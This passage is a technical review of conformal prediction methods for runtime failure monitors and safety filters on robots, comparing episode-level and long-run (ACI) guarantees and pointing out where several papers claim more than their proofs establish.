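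If an alarm stops the robot, there may be no label, and the threshold keeps falling, as in the earlier example. A developer could let the robot continue after a randomly chosen half of its alarms and count each false alarm found this way twice. This would give the right correction on average, but the guarantee would then depend on chance instead of holding for every sequence. Letting the robot continue may also be unacceptable if a failure could hurt someone.

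All the evidence on false alarms comes from simulation. Jadhav and colleagues also used recordings of 434 runs on real robot arms, but they report no false-alarm rate for them. They had only five runs for calibration, so they had to set the target false-alarm rate at 50%. A 10% target needs at least nine successful calibration runs.

### When the score stops working

No threshold rule can make a monitor useful once its score stops separating failures from successes. If failures and successes have the same score distribution, a threshold with a 10% false-alarm rate also catches only 10% of failures. The monitor would then be useless even though SFF's guarantee would still hold.

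The real-robot recordings show that this can happen. Jadhav and colleagues switched the monitors without warning to a different task or a different version of the policy. They measured how often a failed run had a higher peak score than a successful run of the same task, where 50% is chance. The original monitor's rate fell from 62% on the task it had trained on to 54% after the switch. SFF, which kept refitting its last layer, reached 66% after the switch. A monitor that was notified of the switch and started afresh on the new task's runs reached 61%.

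In simulation, refitting improved the ranking by 2 to 5 percentage points on four of the five suites set aside for testing and made no clear difference on the fifth. But on the original real-robot task, before any switch, SFF did worse than the monitor that never updated, reaching 56% compared with 62%.

The improvement also takes time, because each episode provides only one label. Over the first ten real-robot runs after a switch, SFF and the original monitor both ranked failures correctly 53% of the time. Over runs 21 to 30, SFF did so 71% of the time and the original monitor 51%. Right after a change, SFF's threshold rule can therefore hold the false-alarm rate near its target while the monitor is barely better than chance at recognizing failures.

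## Can a threshold adapt during an episode and still keep an episode-level guarantee?

Jadhav and colleagues' monitor moves its threshold only between episodes. A threshold can also move during an episode and keep the bound on false alarms if the developer calibrates the moving threshold on whole successful episodes. *Conformalized Adaptive Forecasting of Heterogeneous Trajectories* (Zhou, Lindemann and Sesia, 2024) does this for forecasts of moving objects such as pedestrians. Some pedestrians are much harder to predict than others, so a prediction band fixed in advance is too wide for most and too narrow for the rest. A fixed threshold can have the same problem on a robot whose scores are noisier in some successful episodes than in others.

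### Adapting first, calibrating afterward

The method is called CAFHT. It has five steps:

1. Train a forecaster on separate trajectories. At each step it predicts the object's next position.
2. Run ACI on each calibration trajectory, always from the same starting settings. This gives a range around each prediction that widens after a miss and narrows otherwise.
3. For each calibration trajectory, record the excess E, the largest distance by which the true position falls outside its range at any step. If it never does, E is 0.
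4. Sort these excesses and let h be the k-th smallest, with k as before.
5. Run ACI in the same way on the new trajectory and widen every range by h on both sides.

The new trajectory leaves the widened band at some step exactly when its excess is larger than h. Each excess depends only on its own trajectory and on a rule that all trajectories share, so swapping two trajectories swaps their excesses. The excesses are therefore exchangeable, and the rank argument bounds the probability of leaving the band at any step by α. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (2026) points out that the exchangeability assumption applies to whole trajectories, not to their steps. The range at step 80 can therefore depend on everything that happened in steps 1 to 79.

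ACI must keep updating based on misses of its original range. If it used misses of the widened range instead, it would apply a different update rule to the new trajectory than to the calibration trajectories.

The proof holds for ACI and for any other rule that looks only at the episode's own past and restarts in the same way each time. Zhou and colleagues also use a rule other than ACI. The developer has to fix the step size before calibrating, because trying several on the calibration trajectories and keeping the one with the narrowest bands would break exchangeability with the new trajectory. Zhou and colleagues use half of the calibration trajectories to choose the step size and the other half to compute h.

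### A towel monitor with nine calibration episodes

A failure monitor needs only the upper edge of the band. Suppose an inner threshold starts every towel-folding episode at 0.5 and follows ACI with a target of 10% and a step size of 0.05. It rises by 0.045 after each score above it and falls by 0.005 after each other step. The developer runs this rule over nine successful episodes and records the largest excess in each. With α at 0.1, k = ⌈10 × 0.9⌉ = 9, so h is the largest of the nine, say 0.12. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds the inner threshold by more than 0.12. Here is the start of a new episode:

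| Step | Inner threshold | Alarm threshold | Score | Above inner threshold? | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.620 | 0.55 | Yes | No |
| 2 | 0.545 | 0.665 | 0.64 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 0.590 | 0.710 | 0.68 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0.635 | 0.755 | 0.60 | No | No |
| 5 | 0.630 | 0.750 | 0.80 | Yes | Yes |

The scores at steps 2 and 3 would have triggered an alarm at the starting threshold of 0.62, but the threshold had already adapted to a noisy episode. The excess at step 5 is 0.17. If the episode is a success, the probability that its largest excess is greater than all nine calibration excesses is at most 1/10.

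The inner threshold has to restart at 0.5 at the start of every episode. Suppose the developer carries it over, and the last episode ended with a quiet push during which the score stayed at 0.2 for 60 steps, so the inner threshold fell from 0.5 to 0.2. If the next episode opens with an ordinary score of 0.45, the excess is already 0.25 and the monitor raises a false alarm at once. All nine calibration episodes started at 0.5, so h doesn't account for this. Carrying the threshold over also makes each excess depend on earlier episodes. Swapping two episodes then changes the excesses, so the rank argument fails.

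Even with a proper restart, the guarantee covers only successful episodes, and adaptation can make the monitor miss failures. Suppose a failing robot's score starts at 0.5 and never rises by more than 0.045 in one step. Whenever the score is above the inner threshold, the threshold also rises by 0.045, so the gap between them can't grow. Otherwise, the threshold falls by 0.005, so the score can exceed it by at most 0.045 + 0.005 = 0.05 at the next step. The excess never reaches 0.12, so the monitor raises no alarm even if the score climbs to 1 within 12 steps. A constant threshold of 0.8 would catch this failure.

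It may be safer to let the threshold adapt only during the first few steps, or only in response to something a failure wouldn't change, such as the brightness of the room. Either rule keeps the false-alarm bound.

### How much adaptation helps

Zhou and colleagues tested CAFHT on simulated trajectories of 100 steps, in which the noise grew over time. One trajectory in ten was "hard", with ten times the noise variance of the others. They scaled the data to lie between −1 and 1, so the widest possible band has a width of 2. They used 2,000 trajectories, a quarter of them for calibration. The next table gives the results for a target of 90%.

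| Method | Average width | All trajectories fully covered | Easy ones | Hard ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACI alone | 0.063 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Band fixed in advance, calibrated on peaks | 0.308 | 90.3% | 99.6% | 6.0% |
| CAFHT | 0.163 | 89.9% | 92.6% | 65.6% |
| Each step calibrated separately at α/100 | 2.000 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |

Under ACI alone, every trajectory left its range at least once. This illustrates the point in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time Trajectories under Random Sampling* (2026) that ACI guarantees coverage asymptotically but not simultaneously. The last method in the table needs 999 calibration trajectories for an error level of 0.1% per step but had only 500, so its band covered the entire scale.

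The fixed band and CAFHT meet the same guarantee but distribute their errors differently. If these were failure monitors and all the trajectories were successes, the fixed band would interrupt 94% of the noisy episodes and almost none of the others, while CAFHT would interrupt 34% of the noisy episodes and 7% of the others.

Adapting takes time, so short episodes benefit less. With only 5 steps per trajectory, CAFHT covered 13.6% of the hard trajectories and the fixed band covered 6.7%. The benefit was also smaller when the noise level stayed constant over time. In that setting, with 100 steps, CAFHT covered 27.3% of the hard trajectories and the fixed band covered 6.3%.

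Zhou and colleagues also changed the conditions after calibration by making hard trajectories more common in the test data.

| Share of hard trajectories in the test (10% in calibration) | Not fully covered, fixed band | Not fully covered, CAFHT |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.2% | 12.3% |
| 50% | 47.0% | 20.5% |
| 90% | 84.8% | 30.8% |

CAFHT gets worse much more slowly, but it misses the 10% target in every row. The change is also mild, since it only alters the proportions of two trajectory types that were both in the calibration data. The results are close to a weighted average of CAFHT's error rates in the previous table. With 90% hard trajectories, for example, that average is 0.9 × 34.4% + 0.1 × 7.4% = 31.7%. The experiment doesn't show how CAFHT would handle a type of trajectory that was absent from calibration.

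### Does the long-run average survive?

CAFHT can only widen ACI's ranges, and widening a range can only remove errors. The long-run fraction of errors on a trajectory is therefore at most α, and it could be zero if h is large enough. Zhou and colleagues conclude from the same widening that CAFHT also keeps ACI's long-run guarantee, with the fraction converging to exactly α, but that doesn't follow. The error doesn't affect the episode-level guarantee, because its proof doesn't use this claim.

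For a monitor, "at most α" is the better property, since it doesn't force alarms on a robot that never fails.

Restarting ACI at each episode slightly loosens the upper limit on errors, because ACI's guarantee is for one sequence that never ends. With a starting error level of 0.1 and a step size of 0.05, ACI can exceed its target by up to 3 errors, and it can do so again after each restart. In episodes of 200 steps, this allows up to 23 errors per episode, or 11.5% of steps, however many episodes the robot completes.

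### A guarantee that mixes both kinds

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) combines ACI with calibration on whole trajectories in a different way. Its program overrides a robot's policy when the next action looks unsafe. The program relies on a world model, a network that predicts a compact description of the next camera image. When the image arrives, the program computes the actual description and measures the prediction error as its distance from the predicted one. ACI therefore gets correct feedback at every step, which a failure monitor does not.

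ACI converts past prediction errors into a radius qₜ, and the program evaluates an action by the worst state within that radius of the prediction. A very large radius would include physically implausible states, so Cao and Bansal cap it at q_max. For each calibration trajectory, they find the radius that the prediction error exceeds on a fraction α_traj of steps. They set q_max to the (1 − α_cal) quantile of these radii.

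Let T be the number of steps in the trajectory. The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − α_cal, the fraction of steps on which the prediction error exceeds the capped radius is at most

α + α_traj + r_T,

where r_T is the bound derived earlier on how far ACI's error rate can lie from its target after T steps.

A prediction error above the capped radius must be above qₜ or above q_max. ACI limits the fraction of steps above qₜ to α + r_T on any sequence, and the calibration limits the fraction above q_max to α_traj with probability at least 1 − α_cal. Adding the two limits proves the theorem.

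With α and α_traj at 0.1, a step size of 0.05 and 200 steps, r_T is 0.095 and the bound is 0.295, which allows 59 bad steps. This is looser than necessary, because the theorem needs only ACI's upper limit of 3 errors above target, and using that limit reduces the 59 to 43. Still, the theorem only gives a probability that an episode has too many bad steps, not that it has at least one.

The settings that Cao and Bansal used give weaker bounds. Here they are applied to an episode of 200 steps:

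| | Simulated arm | Physical arm |
|---|---|---|
| ACI target α | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| α_traj | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| α_cal | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Calibration trajectories | 100 | 30 |
| Bad steps allowed in 200 | 77 | 107 |
| Probability that the limit holds | 95% | 75% |

On the physical arm, the theorem allows more than half of the steps in an episode to be bad, and one episode in four to exceed that limit.

Without the cap, ACI alone would limit the fraction of bad steps to α + r_T on every sequence. The cap removes the very large radii that ACI's proof depends on, and the calibration limits how much this weakens the guarantee but doesn't strengthen it beyond what ACI alone would give. Setting α_traj to zero would not produce an episode-level guarantee either, because ACI's radius is often below the cap. CAFHT gets one by calibrating the amount by which the errors exceed the adaptive range.

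The experiments support the new method better than the theorem does. In a simple simulation of a car entering a slippery area, two competing methods did not react, and the car hit an obstacle. The new method detected the growing prediction errors and steered away. In another simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. In normal conditions, the new method had the fewest failures and a comparable success rate. When Cao and Bansal delayed the camera images or changed the model's time step, it had the highest success rate. One competitor had fewer failures in those tests, but it often stalled without finishing the task.

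On hardware, the arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a trash can. Cao and Bansal replayed recorded successes and failures in 480 runs. With delayed images, the new program prevented twice as many failures as the best competitor. These tests measured failures and completed tasks, not how often the prediction error exceeded the radius. Cao and Bansal say their method gives no formal safety guarantee. They also note that the program's own interventions can break exchangeability, since recovery movements may be missing from the calibration data.

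### The cost of covering the whole episode

Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, measured how much wider a monitor's error margin must be to give an episode-level guarantee. Their monitor uses images to estimate how far a robot or car is from breaking a rule, such as "the space ahead has been clear for the last 16 steps". It subtracts the error margin, called the radius, from this estimate and certifies the step as safe if the result is not negative.

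The developer can calibrate this radius on the largest error in each calibration episode, which gives a bound that holds at every step of a new episode with 90% probability. Calibrating on the error at one random step per episode instead gives a bound that holds at a random step with 90% probability, so on average it fails at no more than 10% of an episode's steps. Both options assume exchangeable episodes, and neither uses ACI. The next table compares them for the version of the monitor that predicts each rule's value directly, on a simulated pedestrian crossing and on recorded traffic from Waymo.

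| Rule | Radius, random step | Radius, whole episode | Steps certified, random step | Steps certified, whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing: clear ahead, last step | 0.33 | 5.78 | 98.9% | 54.2% |
| Crossing: clear ahead, last 16 steps | 0.56 | 5.61 | 87.4% | 36.5% |
| Crossing: clear ahead and to the left, last 4 steps | 1.00 | 6.46 | 76.1% | 8.1% |
| Waymo: clear ahead, last step | 0.81 | 5.96 | 98.1% | 70.7% |

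In the first row, covering the whole episode makes the radius 17 times as large. The space ahead was clear at practically every step, but the monitor could certify only about half of the steps. With the random-step option, at least 99.7% of certifications were correct in all four rows. That figure is per step, so it doesn't show how many episodes contained a wrong certification.

The same radius applies to every episode here, so the few episodes with the largest errors determine its size. An adaptive radius like CAFHT's might be less conservative, but Hoxha and colleagues leave adaptive methods to future work.

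### Keeping the guarantee while the policy changes

Retraining a robot's policy invalidates its old calibration. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) addresses a version of this problem in which a car plans its path near a pedestrian who reacts to it. The car keeps a safety radius around the pedestrian's predicted path. A new driving policy changes how the pedestrian moves, and therefore the radius the car needs.

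The method works in rounds. In each round, the car runs one policy many times and records the pedestrian's largest deviation from the predicted path in each run. A conformal quantile of these deviations, q, is a valid radius for the current policy. For the next policy, the method uses

r = q + β × (largest change in the car's controls at any step),

where β limits how far a change in the controls can move the pedestrian. The new controls depend on r and r depends on the new controls, so the method solves for both together.

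The guarantee is stronger than the usual average over calibration sets. With 95% confidence in the calibration data, at least 90% of runs under the next policy are safe. This requires calibrating at a stricter level than 10%, namely

0.1 − √(ln 20 / 2n)

for n runs per round. The level is 6.1% for 1,000 runs and 1.3% for 200, and with fewer than 150 runs it is negative, so no finite radius would do.

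In the simulated car experiment, with 1,000 runs per round, the method shrank the radius from a cautious starting value to about 0.78 while keeping coverage at its target. A simpler method that recalibrated each round but left out the β term produced a radius that covered almost none of the pedestrian's paths in the early rounds. In a second experiment with quadcopters, no method had a collision, so the extra margin made no difference to safety. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters, which had learned to avoid collisions themselves.

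β is hard to know. It comes from limits on how strongly each step depends on the one before, and these effects accumulate over the episode. If all the limits equal 1, β for a 200-step episode is 40,200, which would make the radius useless. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues allow β to be estimated from data, but the guarantee then depends on that estimate. The method also needs a starting radius already known to be safe.

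A failure monitor could use the same idea after retraining by adding a margin for how much the new policy can raise the peak scores of successful episodes, but nobody has a useful bound on that increase for a large neural network. Zhao and colleagues' correction for limited shifts has the same problem.

### Why no threshold rule can cover every change

All of these episode-level guarantees need either exchangeable episodes or a known limit on the change. A monitor that uses only scores can't avoid this requirement. Suppose it had to keep false alarms at or below 10% after any change. Some change could make successful episodes produce exactly the scores that failures produce now. The monitor could therefore raise an alarm with probability at most 10% on any sequence of scores, so it would catch at most 10% of failures.

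A developer can still adapt the threshold within each episode and use feedback between episodes. The inner threshold would restart in each episode, as in CAFHT, and the margin h would follow Jadhav and colleagues' success-only rule. If the excesses stay within a fixed range and the developer learns the outcome of every episode, the share of successes that are interrupted converges to 10%, however conditions change. But in the first episodes after a change, the probability of a false alarm can be as high as 100%.

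## How have robotics papers stated the long-run guarantee, and where is it read as more?

Most robotics papers that use ACI state its theorem correctly, as an average over time. Stronger readings usually come from the surrounding text, such as the problem statement or the abstract, though a few formal results also state more than their proofs establish. Most of these papers apply ACI to predictions, such as where an obstacle will be, so an error is a prediction that misses by more than the allowed margin. The robot soon finds out whether it made one.

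### The single step

Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, plan a drone's path around moving obstacles. They set out to satisfy a safety constraint with probability at least 1 − α "at each time", which is a per-step guarantee, but they prove an average. Let Pₜ be the probability that the obstacle at step t is inside the region predicted one step earlier. Then

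(1/T) Σ Pₜ ≥ 1 − α − (α₁ + γ)/(γT).

The proof takes the expected value of both sides of ACI's bound on the number of errors. This replaces the count with a sum of error probabilities, so the result looks like a per-step guarantee, but it doesn't determine the probability of an error at any one step.

The drone plans ten steps ahead, keeps every planned position clear of the predicted regions, executes the first step and plans again. If a valid plan exists at every step, the average probability of satisfying the constraint has the same lower bound. Because the theorem bounds only the average, it doesn't solve the problem as posed, although the paper's list of contributions correctly describes the result as "average probabilistic coverage".

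Dixit and colleagues simulated 1,000 throws of a frisbee at the drone for each of two error levels. At 5%, planning remained feasible in 80.9% of the simulations, and the drone avoided the frisbee in all of those. At 2.5%, planning remained feasible in 83.8%, and the drone avoided the frisbee in 99.2% of those. A competing planner based on a Kalman filter remained feasible in about 97% of simulations at both levels and had no collisions in those, but it kept further away from the frisbee. These success rates are for whole flights, a more demanding measure than the theorem's average over steps. But the theorem assumes that a plan always exists, and that assumption failed in nearly a fifth of the simulations at 5%.

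Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) are more careful in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*. Their problem statement requires only that the average coverage probability converge to 1 − α. But they also call this "marginal" coverage, a term that Lindemann and colleagues use for the probability that one new value falls within its range. And they describe the guarantee from Zhao and colleagues' correction for limited shifts as only "slightly stronger" than ACI's, although it bounds the error probability at each step. For a robot about to turn a corner, that guarantee could limit the chance of error at that step to 5%, while ACI's would set no limit for that step.

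### The single episode

Lin and colleagues built a monitor that predicts a car's next five positions and how close it will come to an obstacle. ACI sets a safety margin, and the monitor raises an alarm if the predicted clearance is smaller than the margin. Their theorem covers runs without an alarm. The probability that the car is safe, averaged over the steps of such a run, is at least 1 − α minus a term that shrinks with time. They introduce the theorem as a guarantee on the "overall safety of the system".

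However, the car could crash without warning in every run and the theorem would still hold. In one of the paper's two studies, a run lasts up to 200 steps and monitoring starts at step 15. If the car crashes at the end, only about the last five predictions concern the crash. A monitor that misses all five is wrong about safety on 5 of 185 steps, or 2.7%, which is within the 10% the target allows.

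That study used a simulated model car driving through a square hallway. The changed conditions were missing or noisy laser beams. The other used a race car whose controller was trained with one other car on the track and then run with up to five. The next table gives the share of safety violations that the monitor predicted, followed by the share of alarms that were correct. "Retraining" means the monitor trains extra predictors on trajectories it predicted badly.

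| Setting | Prediction without a margin | Ordinary conformal margin | ACI | ACI with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, normal | 40% / 93% | 66% / 68% | 90% / 56% | Not tested |
| Hallway, five beams missing | 48% / 100% | 56% / 85% | 56% / 92% | 94% / 76% |
| Hallway, noisiest beams | 79% / 97% | 90% / 79% | 96% / 61% | 98% / 79% |
| Track, five other cars | 82% / 71% | 90% / 67% | 97% / 54% | 98% / 59% |

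ACI's coverage stayed within its theoretical limits in both studies. But with five beams missing, ACI on its own missed 44% of the violations, no better than the ordinary margin. Retraining the predictor fixed most of this problem, but no one could have told from the coverage guarantee that retraining was needed.

In *Conformal Decision Theory*, Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) state that they aim to control the long-run average loss. They argue that covering all outcomes simultaneously is more than many decision systems need. Their controller adjusts decisions directly, such as how strongly a robot avoids people, without using prediction regions. It becomes more cautious when the loss is above target and less cautious when it is below.

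This suits their simulated assembly line, where a robot grasps items from a conveyor belt and at most 5% of grasps may fail. One failed grasp is about as bad as another, so the operator cares about the average. Over 1,000 simulations of 2,000 steps each, the average failure rate stayed within the limit, and the controller did as well as one that knew the correct speed in advance.

A guarantee about the average is less useful for a robot crossing a busy square. Lekeufack and colleagues replayed one recorded video of pedestrians and aimed to keep the robot an average of at least 2 meters from the nearest person. They also tested a planner that avoids ACI's prediction regions, as Dixit and colleagues' planner does.

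| Planner | Average distance | Closest distance | Collision? | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 4.06 m | 0.16 m | Yes | 8.6 s |
| Avoids ACI regions, step size 0.01 | 4.58 m | 0.80 m | Yes | 26.7 s |
| New controller, step size 50 | 3.30 m | 0.61 m | Yes | 20.0 s |
| New controller, step size 100 | 3.79 m | 1.14 m | No | 17.4 s |
| New controller, step size 1,000 | 3.60 m | 1.27 m | No | 16.2 s |
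| Very cautious | 6.29 m | 2.27 m | No | Never arrived |

Every planner met the 2-meter target, including the one that ignored people and hit someone, so meeting it doesn't distinguish the safe planners from the others. The new controller did well at the larger step sizes, but its theorem doesn't limit how close the robot comes to anyone. A reader could easily miss this, because the paper also describes the 2 meters as a "radius around human".

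In the abstract, the guarantee of low risk comes without "any assumptions on the world model whatsoever", but the theorem assumes that some setting is "eventually safe", meaning that the average loss is low within a fixed number of steps after the controller becomes cautious enough. Prediction regions meet this condition trivially, because an infinite region always contains the true outcome, but a robot may have no setting that meets it. When ACI's regions grew so large that the robot had to stand still, pedestrians in the recording sometimes walked into it.

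An average error rate also doesn't show how serious each error was. ACI counts a near miss and a crash as one error each, which *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) criticizes as "severity-blindness".

### The start of deployment and the condition just entered

Lin and colleagues used a target miscoverage rate of 0.1 and a step size of 0.005. With these settings, the guaranteed average coverage after T steps is 0.9 − 21/T. This is below zero for the first 23 steps, so it guarantees nothing about them. After 185 steps, about the length of a hallway run, it is 0.786.

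Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, are unusually clear that their guarantee applies to the whole deployment more than to any one task. Their robot follows a controller that pursues the task and switches to a more cautious one when a learned safety value, minus a margin set by ACI, is too low. They call the resulting safety guarantee "soft" and explain that early tasks in effect calibrate the system for later ones. The guarantee therefore offers little assurance to someone who works near the robot on its first day.

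A change in conditions can be worse than a fresh start. During an easy period, ACI makes few errors, so its error level rises and its margins shrink. Suppose the level has risen from 0.1 to 0.3 when a car enters fog. With the same settings, each error lowers the level by 0.0045, so the car could make 67 errors in a row before the level falls below 0. If the error rate over the previous 10,000 steps was 9.5%, the overall rate after those 67 errors would be 10.1%, close to the 10% target.

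*Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* presents two planners with different guarantees. The global planner uses thresholds calibrated in advance, and its theorem bounds the probability of any violation along a path by the sum of the error probabilities at each step. The local planner uses a form of ACI, and its theorem covers only the average error rate over time. The paper nevertheless says the local planner "preserves the probabilistic safety guarantees" of the global one.

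The local planner's theorem is also weaker than the original ACI theorem. The planner keeps its safety margin within fixed limits, so it can't always make an error impossible. The proof therefore assumes that a larger margin always lowers the error probability, that the limits are wide enough to reach the target, and that errors are only weakly dependent over time. These are assumptions about the data, although the paper calls the local guarantee "distribution-free".

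The method uses a statistical test to check whether recent prediction errors still look like the calibration errors, and it turns ACI on when they don't. So just when conditions have changed, the robot loses its guarantee for each step and gets a long-run guarantee that implies little about the next few steps. The experiments show individual simulations, including one where the local planner gets past three moving obstacles and another where a planner without ACI collides, but they don't measure how much this change in guarantee matters.

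### Results that go beyond their proofs

When a paper overstates the guarantee only in its description, a reader can ignore the description and rely on the theorem. In three cases, though, the formal result or its link to the algorithm needs correcting.

The first is the lemma on which Lin and colleagues base their safety theorem. A prediction about the next five steps can be checked only five steps later. ACI should then compare the prediction's error with the margin the monitor used when it made the prediction. Their algorithm uses the current margin instead, so the feedback never tests the lemma's claim that each prediction's error is usually below the margin used with it. The measured coverage stayed within the limits anyway, so the mistake may have little effect in practice. Storing the old margins would repair the proof, but the bound would then allow about five more errors.

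In a corollary, Huriot and colleagues first state, correctly, that unsafe steps under the task controller make up at most a fraction α of all steps in the long run. They then conclude that at least 1 − α of the steps under the task controller are safe, which doesn't follow when that controller runs for only some of the steps. In one experiment with α at 20%, the cautious controller was in charge for 424 of 1,000 steps and the task controller for the other 576. A limit of 200 unsafe steps would be 35% of those 576, so the theorem guarantees only 65% safe steps, not the 80% in the corollary.

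The results were much better than either figure. The learned safety value was too low on 36 steps per run, compared with 140 for a fixed switching threshold and 287 for the task controller alone. The robot reached 1.20 goals per run, about as many as with the fixed threshold (1.16) but far fewer than with the task controller alone (5.92).

In the third case, Dixit and colleagues make a practical change to ACI. When the error level falls below 0, they replace the infinite region with one as large as the largest physically possible prediction error. This is sound because an error, meaning an outcome outside the region, remains impossible. But they also keep the level between 0 and 1. If that means resetting negative levels to 0, the proof fails, because the reset cancels part of the correction for each error. If the prediction errors kept growing, the algorithm could then be wrong at every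 second step, whatever the target. This did not happen in their test on a double pendulum, where the one-step error rates were between 0.9% and 2.4% for a target of 10%.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Xu and colleagues call their functional band "adaptive" because it follows the phases of the task, and Ma and colleagues write that their threshold "adapts" to the normal variation of scores over time. In both cases, the developer computes the whole curve before deployment, and it stays fixed whatever the robot does. In ACI, "adaptive" means that the threshold changes in response to errors during use.

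Because "adaptive" means different things in the two methods, a reader who knows ACI may wrongly assume that an adaptive band will adjust to new lighting, and one who knows functional bands may wrongly assume that an ACI threshold limits the chance of a false alarm in an episode. The time-aware planning paper adds a third meaning, since its "adaptive quantile" is a confidence level chosen so that a feasible path exists. A lower confidence level makes a path easier to find but weakens the guarantee.

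If Xu and colleagues adjusted the error level during use, as they suggest, their monitor would be adaptive in ACI's sense too, but it could lose its episode-level guarantee. What guarantee remains depends on the update:

- If the level changes after every step, the guarantee covers only the long-run share of steps with an alarm.
- If it changes only after successful episodes, as in Jadhav and colleagues' monitor, it covers the long-run share of successes that the monitor interrupts.
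- If the rule restarts in every episode and the developer calibrates it on whole episodes, as Zhou and colleagues do, the episode-level guarantee survives, but not in the changed conditions for which Xu and colleagues suggested the adjustment.

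## Which guarantee does a safety claim about a deployed robot need?

A safety claim needs a bound on missed failures and evidence that the response to an alarm works in time, because harm comes from failures that nobody stops. An episode-level bound on false alarms only limits how often the robot stops for no reason. A monitor that never raises an alarm meets every such bound, in any conditions, and misses every failure. ACI's long-run guarantee provides neither the bound on missed failures nor the evidence about the response. It requires the monitor to raise some alarms, but they can all come while the robot is working normally.

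Suppose a share β of episodes would fail without the monitor. The monitor gives no timely alarm in a share ε of these failures, and after a share ρ of the timely alarms the response doesn't prevent the failure. The share of all episodes that fail despite the monitor is then

β(ε + (1 − ε)ρ).

With β and ε at 5% and ρ at 10%, this is 0.73%. Reducing the miss rate ε to 1% lowers it to 0.55%, while reducing the response's failure rate ρ to 1% lowers it to 0.30%.

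### Calibrating on failed episodes

The rank argument also bounds the probability of missing a failure. If the threshold is just below the lowest peak score from 19 failed episodes, the alarm misses a new failed episode only when that episode's peak is lower than all 19. The probability of this is at most 1/20 if the failed episodes are exchangeable. The minimum number of episodes is the same as for false alarms, but all of them must be failures.

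A developer with both successful and failed episodes can compute two thresholds. The successes give the lowest threshold that keeps the false-alarm limit, and the failures give the highest threshold that keeps the miss limit. If the first is 7.5 and the second is 6, no single threshold keeps both limits, because the score doesn't separate failures from successes well enough. The developer then has to relax one of the limits.

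*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) calibrates warning systems on unsafe cases. A simulator or trained model predicts what will happen next, and a safety score, such as the distance to the nearest car, measures how dangerous that prediction is. The system warns unless the new case scores as safer than nearly all the past cases that turned out unsafe. The paper's bound is slightly looser than the rank argument allows, and the paper recommends about 30 unsafe examples for a 5% limit on misses.

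On driving recordings from Boston and Singapore, the miss rate stayed within its bound, and well under 1% of safe cases triggered a warning. But 50 to 70 of the roughly 105 calibration cases counted as unsafe, which suggests that "unsafe" often meant only that another vehicle came fairly close. A developer who needs actual near-collisions for calibration will find far fewer cases.

In the paper's other test, which is closer to a failure monitor, a network predicted whether a robot's grasp of a synthetic object would succeed. With the miss rate limited to 5%, the system missed 5% of the failed grasps and raised false alarms in 11% of the successful ones. With a 10% limit, it missed 10% and raised false alarms in 4%. When Luo and colleagues replaced the network's prediction with random numbers, the miss rate still met its limit, but 90% to 95% of successful grasps triggered an alarm. A useless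 score can therefore meet a miss limit by raising an alarm almost every time. An operator notices constant alarms at once, but doesn't notice that a silent monitor is faulty until something breaks.

Having too few failures also causes false alarms. Luo and colleagues prove that any warning rule based only on the ranks of the scores must have a false-alarm rate of at least

1 − (N + 1)ε,

where N is the number of unsafe examples. With 50 examples and a 1% miss limit, that is 49%. The floor reaches zero at 99 examples. The share of failures in the data doesn't have to match the share in use, so a developer can go looking for failures, as long as the ones found resemble those that will occur.

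People watching simulations can supply the labels. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watches a policy's runs and stops any that look unsafe. The monitor then raises an alarm when the robot comes within a distance r of any state where the person stopped a run. To set r, the method computes the distance from each of these states to its nearest neighbor among the others and takes the k-th smallest. With 25 unsafe runs and a miss limit of 20%, k = ⌈26 × 0.8⌉ = 21.

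In simulation, a quadcopter crashed in 52% of demonstration flights past obstacles that its planner didn't know about. With a monitor calibrated on 25 crashes, it had no collisions in 50 test flights. This monitor also used the distance to the nearest safe state, which reduced false alarms. A version that used only that distance kept the same miss bound but raised many more false alarms, because a harmless new starting position can lie far from every recorded flight.

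*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* presents monitors that need no failure data. This makes them easier to build, but no one can bound how often they miss failures using successful episodes alone, because those episodes don't show how failures will score.

### An alarm early enough to act on

Feldman and colleagues prove their bound using only the last state of an unsafe run, where the person stopped it. A monitor that raises no alarm during the whole run also raises none at that state, and calibration limits how often the alarm is missing there. The guarantee therefore allows the first alarm to come at the moment of failure. They suggest stopping the simulated runs before an accident, or labeling a state several steps before it.

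The same idea works for any score. If the robot needs 10 steps to stop, the developer records each failed calibration episode's peak only up to 10 steps before the failure. An alarm after that point counts as a miss. These peaks are usually lower, which lowers the threshold and increases false alarms. If one of 19 calibration failures happened within the first 10 steps, even an alarm at the start would have been too late, and the 19 episodes no longer support a 5% limit.

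Katz, Braimah and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents*, include the lead time in their guarantee. Their program monitors an already trained policy and issues warnings a chosen time before failures. They prove that the rate of failures without such a warning stays below a chosen limit if the calibration and test episodes are exchangeable.

A monitor could meet this limit by warning constantly, so Katz and colleagues also train the program to keep false alarms low. In small problems where they could compute the lowest possible false-alarm rate, the program came close to it. They also tested it on simulated humanoid walking and quadcopter flight. When they deliberately broke exchangeability, the rate of unwarned failures rose fairly gradually. This is encouraging, but it is an experimental result that covers only the changes they tried.

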